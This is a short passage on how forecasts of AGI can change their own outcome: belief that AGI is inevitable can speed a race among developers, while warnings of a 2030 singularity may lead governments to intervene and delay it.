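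Forecasts can change how fast developers work. Fisher and Severini observe that people who believe AGI is inevitable feel pressure to build it before their competitors do, which can bring the date forward. The same belief can persuade governments to intervene, so a warning of a singularity in 2030 that would otherwise have been accurate might prevent it from happening that year.
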